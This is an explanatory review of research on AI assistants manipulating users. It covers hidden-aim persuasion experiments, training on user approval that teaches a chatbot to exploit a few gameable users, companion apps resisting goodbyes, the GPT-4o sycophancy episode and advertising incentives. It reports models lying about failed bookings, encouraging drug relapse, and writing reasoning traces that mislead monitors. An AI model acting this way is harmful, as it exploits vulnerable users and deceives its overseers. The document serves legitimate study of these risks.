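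Developers therefore can't measure a system's influence by counting manipulative phrases. A system could use few of them and still be very effective, like the assistant that mentions the Thursday group only because it will keep the woman paying. Developers also can't assume that an assistant did no harm because it failed to persuade. If it made someone feel guilty without changing their mind, it has still done process harm.

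These studies provide limited evidence about exploitative user modeling. Their outcome measures don't distinguish people swayed by good reasons from people who gave in to pressure. Results in India differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so no single figure describes how manipulable people are. The researchers also leave highly personalized manipulation of vulnerable people to future work.

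### A hidden aim, with and without a profile

The experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the book-club case because it combined a hidden aim with personal information. Each of the 1,035 participants, who were in the US and UK, picked an everyday question about something like money, health or a relationship. They filled in a long questionnaire about their background, personality, moral values and life goals. They then rated a statement related to the question from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and rated the statement again.

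For some participants, GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user emotionally dependent on it, getting them to share unnecessary personal details or steering them toward sponsored products. For others, the hidden aim was prosocial, such as encouraging support from friends or pointing out a cheaper option. A last group talked to a neutral assistant. Within each of these groups, half the conversations used the person's questionnaire answers. These are the average movements in the direction of the hidden aim:

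| Hidden aim | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |

Only the harmful aims shifted participants' views. Shen and colleagues point out that many participants may already have agreed with the prosocial statements, which would have left little room for their views to shift. The result therefore doesn't show that people find bad advice more convincing.

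The profile made no significant difference in either row. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that personal information makes manipulation more effective, but it is weaker than it looks. Based on the published averages and spreads, the result for harmful aims is compatible with anything from a loss of about four points to a gain of about five, and a gain of five would be half as much again as the effect without a profile. The prompt also limited the model, which had to tailor its arguments without revealing that it had the profile and could not bring up traits the user hadn't mentioned. The profile did have some effect on the messages, since readers who rated a sample of 17 conversations found the tailored ones more personalized, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.0. The comparison appears in the first version of the paper but not in the current one.

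The model without a profile could still learn about the person from the conversation. It was instructed to keep its information generic but also to attune to the user's emotional state. The experiment therefore compares a questionnaire with no questionnaire, and provides little evidence about what would happen if a model could not form any impression of the user.

Shen and colleagues also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulation on their conversations, but none of the scores tracked how much people's beliefs had changed. Asking language models to predict the second rating from the conversation and the first rating worked better. Across four models, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores helped one model a little and made almost no difference to the others. The poor results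 from existing detection methods fit with the Google DeepMind result. These methods score features of the text, and the features that make a message manipulative don't reliably make it effective at changing beliefs.

An earlier experiment also suggests that an assistant's aim matters more than its technique. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict, with help from one of three assistants. One was neutral, one had a hidden incentive to steer the person toward a harmful option, and one had the same incentive plus a set of explicit psychological strategies. People moved toward harmful options substantially more often with either manipulative assistant than with the neutral one, but the strategies added little to the effect of the hidden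 incentive. People were also more susceptible in financial decisions, perhaps because they expected advice about numbers to be objective.

In all these studies, the experimenters supplied the aim. A modern chat model can pursue that aim effectively without instruction in manipulation, and it seems to gain little from a list of tactics or a questionnaire. As in the insurance example, much depends on whom the assistant is working to benefit.

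### Instructing a model to be accurate

If models persuade people through factual claims, limiting a model to true claims should limit what it can persuade people of. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the named theories false.

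The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When GPT-4o was not told to be accurate, it was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracies as at lowering it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference to this. People rated the arguments for a conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds and had no significant effect on its ability to reduce belief.

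Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model made no real attempt to promote the conspiracy. This happened in about 15 percent of cases where the researchers had told it to do so while staying accurate, and it often ended up arguing the opposite as it set out the facts. Even when it did try, it was only 64 percent as effective as the standard model without the accuracy instruction.

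In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, and 41 to 89 percent of their claims supporting the theories were false. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So developers can evidently train a capable model to resist this kind of misuse, but three of the four had not done so for these models.

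The damage was also reversible, at least straight away. After the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims brought belief below its starting level. Outside the experiment, though, someone would have to know that a correction was needed.

An accuracy instruction is a simple safeguard, but it probably protects people less in their private decisions than against conspiracy theories. There is little true evidence that the moon landing was fake, so a model that can't invent evidence has little to argue with. But there are many true reasons to keep a book-club membership, and an assistant that mentions the Thursday group and leaves out how to cancel has made no false claim. Costello and colleagues found signs of this problem even with conspiracy theories. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, GPT-4o still raised belief by between 5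 and 12 points by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Psychologists call this paltering, and checking each claim separately can't detect it.

### How much a user model is worth to a manipulator

When the user model is a profile, it seems to add little to political persuasion. A campaign trying to change opinion on a tax can have a model present dozens of facts to everyone, and also giving the model each voter's age and party gains less than a point. This weakens the second premise of the case for alarm. It also means that banning assistants from storing personal details would do little to make them less persuasive on public questions.

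Private decisions are different because the relevant facts are mostly about the person. A model can't learn from general knowledge whether the book-club member would enjoy the Thursday group, what she fears about the calls or how tight her budget is. It can't cover every possibility by listing 37 claims, and it may have only one reply before she cancels. Of the experiments here, only the *Puppet* study gave models both a hidden aim and a profile for such decisions, and it couldn't have ruled out a gain of several points.

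An instruction to be accurate might even make a user model more useful to a manipulator. A system free to invent evidence can make up something that would convince almost anyone, but one that has to tell the truth must find true facts that will move this particular person and leave out those that would move them the other way. Against the MindGames bot, o3 needed a written description of the target to do this. No experiment with people has yet tested whether a description that the model writes itself during a conversation would also help. A simple experiment could test this using the same model and the same hidden aim for all participants. Half would get a version that writes out what the participant believes and wants before each reply, and half would get one that reasons for as long about the topic alone.

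A user model can also help a manipulator choose whom to approach, even if it doesn't make the messages more persuasive. Costello and colleagues used participants' characteristics to estimate how much their belief in a conspiracy theory would differ depending on whether they heard arguments for it or against it. The estimated difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. Political views, religiosity, race and age, all common in demographic profiles, didn't reliably predict who was easy to move. The best predictor was how much someone trusted AI, which an assistant may well be able to judge from how that person talks to it.

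## Training on user approval: when models learn whom to exploit

In the experiments with people, researchers told the model what to aim for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead rewarded a chatbot only for getting a thumbs up from simulated users, a few of whom approved of harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize those few and gave harmful advice almost only to them. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a training incentive can lead a model to use information about users against them.

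Companies have good reasons to train on user approval. Users give it for free, in far larger amounts than paid annotators could supply, and a product that pleases people gets more use. Williams and colleagues note that some companies already do this.

### Four settings and a stream of ratings

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Struggles with something like gambling, drugs or anger | Encourage the harmful behavior |
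| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Play down the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | Asks a loaded political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. The training then repeated four steps:

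1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with ordinary safety training, replies to the users.
2. Another language model puts itself in each user's place and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. Out of every 160 conversations, the software marks the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like the first ten more likely and replies like the last ten less likely.

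Williams and colleagues first made all the simulated users "gameable", meaning that a model can influence them by harmful means to give positive feedback. Before training, the model behaved well almost all the time, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. When a user who had received an organ transplant wondered about skipping a day of anti-rejection medication, the trained model answered that one missed dose surely wouldn't make a huge difference.

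### Two percent of users

Not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in that setting. The model could read notes on each user, like the memory that some chatbots keep. The notes gave gameable users traits such as depending too much on the chatbot's advice, and described the others as independent. The ratings also differed, because a gameable overspender wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending, while a non-gameable one wanted it to advise against it.

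Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to harm them while treating the rest properly. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo, who has yelled at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the model praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him his staff and family were weak and he should yell at them more.

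The percentage of gameable users barely affected how often the model harmed them. A blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the absolute number of examples matters more, just as a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5 percent of its training text is about it. If so, a popular product could have enough gameable users for the model to learn from, even if they were only one in a thousand.

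The average ratings show why this policy earns the most reward. The last column combines the other two for a population in which 2 percent of users are gameable.

| Version of the model | Gameable users | Other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

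On these figures, harmful encouragement gains about 4.3 points with a gameable user and loses about 5.7 with anyone else. It therefore pays only if the chance that a user is gameable is above

$$\frac{5.72}{4.31 + 5.72} \approx 0.57$$

This estimate is rough because the ratings come from models with different training. But it implies that with only 2 percent of users gameable, the model, like the insurance seller, benefits from exploitation only if it can tell users apart.

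The exploitation adds almost nothing to average satisfaction. If the model in the last row had kept treating gameable users as the original did, the overall average would have been 7.08 instead of 7.13. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from serving everyone else better. A developer could give up the rest with little loss in satisfaction, but would first have to notice the problem, which the average rating doesn't reveal.

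The model learned whom to target even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible. In one version of follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. In other versions, it had no notes. When users' first messages differed only subtly, it struggled to tell them apart from one message but did better after a second exchange. In the hardest versions, it acted harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

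The model needed only a sign that predicted which users would approve, so it may not have had any concept of vulnerability. The experiment also didn't involve explicit user modeling, since the notes described the user and the model wrote no description of its own during training. Training a model to write accurate descriptions of users might still increase the danger by giving it more signs to use when a message alone is ambiguous.

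### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models, where lower scores are better. Two measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, by checking how much a user's hints change the model's quiz answers or its opinion of a piece of writing. The third measures how often the model's sentence completions are toxic.

| Therapy model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in opinions | Toxicity |
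|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same as the original on these tests, which contain no notes about a dependent user and so don't trigger the harmful conduct. In a reply below the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding such notes to the test prompts would expose much more of it with little extra work. But testers would need to know which signs to add, and they would probably not think to check an arbitrary trait, such as whether the user likes red.

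The behavior also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. A model trained only in the advice setting lied about bookings, and its average rating in the booking setting rose from 2.91 before training to 7.68 after.

### Safety data and a judge that filters

The first safeguard was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, harm fell only slightly. But in the therapy setting, the model trained this way did better than the original on all three tests, so the safeguard mostly hid the problem.

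The second safeguard was a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version solved the problem or was clearly better than the others.

Filtering the training data failed in the therapy and politics settings. The judge recognized most of the harmful replies, but the model learned from the borderline ones that got through. Slightly more indulgent replies earned slightly higher ratings, and the model extrapolated to replies far worse than any it had trained on. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually rejected almost every conversation. A developer could still use the same judge to block replies before users saw them, which worked fairly well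 in these two settings.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to recognize the harm. The judge had access to the booking errors, and its instructions listed hiding them as an example of deception. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them. When a user wanted a film festival pass, it said that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll called this a game of whack-a-mole. The incentive remains after each fix, and the next version of the behavior may be harder to spot. In the book club, a filter might stop the assistant from dwelling on the woman's quiet evenings, but the assistant might then learn to ask whether two calls were really a fair trial.

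### What the model wrote when it could reason

These models weren't trained to write reasoning traces, but after training, Williams and colleagues gave some of them a private scratchpad to see how the models would explain their behavior. Most of the examples come from a therapy model trained on a mix of users, 10 percent of whom were gameable. Gentler prompts produced vague remarks about helping, so the researchers used one that told the model to keep asking why it wanted what it wanted until it reached "the root" of its motivation. They read the traces closely but didn't measure how common each pattern was.

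The traces almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. One invented user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid that exhaustion would cost him his job. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the trace gave the goal as helping him feel better and stay employed, and concluded that the drug was the only way. It included a plan to leave out the drug's harms. It also contained the line "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy", which resembles the reasoning about retention in the book club trace. When the notes described Pedro as open to other ways of coping, both the trace and the reply urged him not to relapse.

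In some traces, the model openly planned manipulation. In one trace about a woman tempted by a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent, the model noted that she was easily influenced and added, "so I'll use this to my advantage". The model rarely gave a harmful motive without also appealing to the user's interests.

Williams and colleagues then tried to remove any excuse for recommending methamphetamine by telling the model that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die in agony if he took it. Most of the traces still ended in a recommendation to take the drug. In one, the model dismissed the doctors as wrong, and in another it misread the notes as saying that he would die without the drug. One attempt in 20 ended in safe advice, the only time in the analysis that reasoning led the model away from the harmful answer.

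The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). They suggest that the model may have absorbed the justifications it had learned to give users. They also warn that the traces may not reflect what produced the replies. The prompt is another reason for caution, because a model told to find the root of its motivation will write something that looks like a root motivation.

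A monitor could easily flag Pedro's trace, but the booking model trained with the filter wrote one that is much harder to flag. A user wanted flights to Bali but had said they were worried about monkeys at the temples, and the flight search had failed. In its trace, the model planned to acknowledge the worry and suggest dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, and described this as showing empathy. The trace didn't mention the failed search. A monitor that read only the trace would see a considerate travel agent. Later researchers have tested how often this kind of reasoning misleads a monitor.

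### Simulated users, real users and other models

One obvious limitation is that a language model played the users, following instructions on what to reward. Some settings are also contrived. The booking tool always fails, and people who take the harmful action always enjoy it. The study can't establish how often approval training leads to exploitation in real products, and Williams and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

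The researchers reply that the result needs only a small minority of real users to give feedback like this. Some people reward validation, many judge advice before they see its consequences, and nobody can mark down an error they can't see. An experiment on real people in therapy would also be hard to justify ethically. The researchers point to a separate study with human raters, in which training on approval taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

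Evidence from real users supports part of this reply. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed Claude.ai conversations for their potential to leave users with distorted beliefs, or with value judgments and actions that weren't really their own. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Users may simply like handing over decisions, and they rated the advice soon after getting it. But training a system on those ratings would have rewarded it for producing more such conversations. In a broader sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, which is well below 2 percent, though a vulnerable user isn't necessarily a gameable one.

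Training on real user approval has also produced milder gaming. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for replies likely to get a "Love" reaction. When they gave this reward a high weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, because users had often reacted with "Love" to messages that ended with "bye, sending love!". The model had found a simple trick that worked on users in general, and the experiment gives no sign that it targeted particular users.

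Llama-3-8B is small and old, but Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), the most informative follow-up, complicates that prediction. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, where half the users were gameable. They measured how much more harmful each model was to gameable users than to others, and how that gap correlated with the model's size and general capability. A correlation of 1 would mean the gap always grew with size or capability, and −1 that it always shrank.

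| Setting | How the model could recognize gameable users | Correlation with size | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Notes stated their traits | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Advice on an action | From the style of the message | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Politics | From the style of the message | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting, where they found harmless ways to earn high ratings, but more exploitative in the two settings where they had to infer what kind of person was writing, as an assistant usually must. Further tests by Eshuijs and colleagues traced this difference to features such as the therapist role and the need to infer the user's type. This is some of the best evidence that skill at reading users makes models more exploitative when exploitation is rewarded. But it is a correlation across 11 models, and larger models may just learn whatever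 earns reward more quickly.

The training method also affected the risk. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from behavior it already produced fairly often. The original study picked the ten best conversations out of 160, which lets a rare harmful reply into the training data. Developers can therefore reduce the risk through their choice of method, although comparing five replies didn't prevent exploitation. None of the 11 models was recent, and nobody appears to have published the experiment with a frontier model.

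### Rewarding what is good for the user later

If people rate advice too early, one remedy is to ask them later. In *RLHS* (2025), raters saw a simulation of the advice's consequences before judging it. Models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations and in experiments with people, and users remained satisfied. A delayed rating would easily solve the problem of the invented restaurant booking, since the user would have arrived to find no table. But a rating based on a simulation is only as good as the simulation, and *RLHS* acknowledges that simple ones may miss consequences that unfold over many stages.

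Other proposals use real consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for tracking how people's judgments of an answer change after the conversation. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviors over different periods instead of a single reaction, so developers can see which behavior the model is gaming and penalize it.

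Rewarding a model over a longer period doesn't by itself make the reward serve the user. The book club could reward its assistant for twelve months of continued subscription, which is a long-term target but the wrong one. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. Their own attempts at such training, with up to ten turns, were too unstable to produce more harm than training on short conversations did. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) asks developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period and by which values.

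Even a sincere attempt to reward the woman's welfare could end up rewarding manipulation. Suppose the club asked her a year later whether she was glad she had stayed, and rewarded the assistant if she said yes. If the assistant had manipulated her into staying and she had since made friends, she might well say yes.

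## Deployed assistants: incidents, field evidence and rules

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that it had trained partly on users' approval. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

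### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

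If OpenAI's explanation is right, changing the weights was enough to change the behavior, as in the insurance example. But OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and included no results for versions of the model with one change removed, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

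The tests before launch had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on that measure, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured it specifically.

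OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block launches over behavior problems.

The episode confirms that training on approval can change a real product in a way its developer didn't want. But OpenAI describes a general shift toward pleasing people, so the episode doesn't confirm the more worrying result from Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot learned to exploit the few users who would reward it.

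### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app. After four exchanges it sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply.

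| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Ads | Paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 62 | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 53 | No | Yes |
| Chai | 27 | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | No | No |

The first five apps replied manipulatively 374 times out of 1,000. The most common tactic, used in 128 replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Another 79 replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 74 pressed the user to answer a question. In 58, the chatbot tempted the user to stay with something they would otherwise miss. In 50, it wrote as if it could physically stop the user from going, and in 12 it ignored the goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.

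De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a company's aims affect how its chatbot behaves. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and the other rates in the table don't closely match differences in income. Chai carries ads but had the lowest rate of the five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover might cling to the user even if the company never told it to keep people online.

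The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and were told to say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. An appeal to guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?") kept them for only 42 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or to push back in anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave.

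None of this required much of a user model. The researchers used new accounts or fresh chats, so the apps had only a few messages to work from, and they exploited only the fact that the user was leaving. A better user model might help an app choose a tactic, since a hook that makes one person curious may irritate another. The audit can't show whether any app does this, because it gave the apps so little information about each user.

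In a further experiment, the same tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, and needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. A company that measures minutes per session would see the longer sessions immediately, but would notice the harm to retention and reputation much later, if at all.

### The missing effects in politics

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI was changing minds in the US midterm elections and on social media and found almost none, even though AI models out-argue champion debaters in experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7 percent of them, and 10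 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters texted. None of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject had gained a real audience.

The election result is the weakest part of this case. Many things move a late vote, and the ads could have helped the Republicans a little while other factors hurt them. Ads also differ from conversations. The texting figures are more informative because they show that the process broke down before any persuasion began. Simon had made the same point in September, arguing that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention or shifting a view they have already settled on. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional campaigning,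 but not drastically so.

The skeptics' best evidence is an experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with the features of a commercial assistant and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue quietly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening over the next eight weeks. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

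| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support if the policy were on a ballot | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The one-point shift in the first column could easily be due to chance. The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income and did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations. Of the people it was supposed to influence, 40 percent never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings.

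The scarcity of openings for an argument explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received an argument, the effect was just 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings received the argument more than twice as often, but their views shifted no more. A couple of sentences about basic income in the middle of a chat about rent is a weak attempt at persuasion. A stronger attempt would be easier to notice, and even after this one people rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it.

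### What this leaves open

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) cites a field experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counselor. Linch still judges that current AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at influencing people in the broad sense, mainly because so little such influence has been observed in the world. The Reddit result conflicts with that judgment less than it might seem to, since everyone on the forum had already offered their attention and asked for an argument.

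But a person who asks an assistant for advice has done that too. The woman in the book club opens the chat, raises the subject and asks what to do, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening or overcome a settled view. We can infer little about such a case from the results of Velez and colleagues. If anything, their open conversation is the closer parallel, though the woman wouldn't know anyone was trying to persuade her. Tadepalli deliberately considers only AI persuasion in politics and social media.

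Private influence would also be hard to detect. Unlike an election, which has a public result, there is no published count of people who kept a subscription because of something an assistant wrote. The woman sees only her own conversation and can't compare it with one from an assistant that wasn't designed to keep her subscribed. Even in the stealth experiment, with thousands of participants and a control group, none of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect. The company running the assistant can measure its influence much more easily, by trying two versions on its customers and counting cancellations.

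This explains why evidence might be missing, but it doesn't show that the influence exists. Velez and colleagues also have a good answer for the political case, which is that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can regularly send it the same questions and look for a slant. That works if the slant is the same for everyone, but it wasn't with the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained. To find tailored influence, auditors would need accounts with realistic histories and would have to vary one personal detail at a time.

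### What assistants know and who pays for them

Ordinary products now use those histories. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations as well as facts it has saved about them, and users can connect accounts such as their email and calendar. Users can also carry this knowledge to another assistant. In the stealth experiment, Velez and colleagues asked people who already used an assistant to have it write a handoff document, which gave the new chatbot their preferences and instructions. If the woman brought such a document to the book club, the club's assistant might start with months of conversations about her move, her budget and her evenings.

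Whether a provider would want to use its knowledge of a user against her depends partly on how it earns money. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers so far and more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

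OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads don't change what ChatGPT answers, so in the insurance example, the advertiser's payoff should have no weight in the answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that people on the free and cheapest plans see ads based on the topic of their current conversation, not past chats or memories.

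Choosing the ad still requires a kind of user model. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a specially built language model that interprets what the user wants across several turns of the conversation, after which the system runs an auction among advertisers. Such targeting can be harmless, since someone planning a camping trip may be glad to see an ad for a tent. But someone who has spent ten minutes describing their debts may be most receptive to an offer that would hurt them.

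In September 2026, OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents, which blur the distinction between answers and ads further. After clicking an ad, a user can talk to an agent sponsored by the business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The seller's payoff can then directly influence what the agent says, much as in the insurance example, although the user has chosen to talk to a seller. The risk of manipulation would depend heavily on how much of the earlier conversation the agent received.

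Purchases made through an assistant create a similar financial interest. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* recounts that in September 2025, OpenAI introduced a way to buy from merchants such as Etsy and Walmart within ChatGPT. A provider that took a share of each sale would gain whenever the user bought something, and most from whichever merchant paid the largest share.

So providers now have a financial interest in some of their users' choices, but this doesn't show that the interest affects answers. The step to watch for is a training reward that includes that interest. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced an expansion of the company's tools for measuring what ads achieve, and reinforcement learning could use measured sales as a reward. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT's answers on them.

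### What developers and the EU forbid

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, said in late 2025 that the assistant must never steer users to pursue its own agenda. This includes steering through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. The assistant also must not adopt revenue for OpenAI as a goal. On political subjects, it may write persuasive material for a broad audience but must not exploit the vulnerabilities of particular people or groups. The Model Spec also calls for some user modeling, because the assistant should consider the intent and context behind a request as well as its literal wording.

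Leaving out how to cancel would be concealment under these rules. But the phrase "an agenda of its own" doesn't quite fit the book club, because the agenda belongs to the business that deployed the assistant.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, deals with that case more directly. A business that builds on Claude may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against the users it is talking to. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. By the constitution's test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. The line "leave out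 how to cancel" in the retention trace fails that test.

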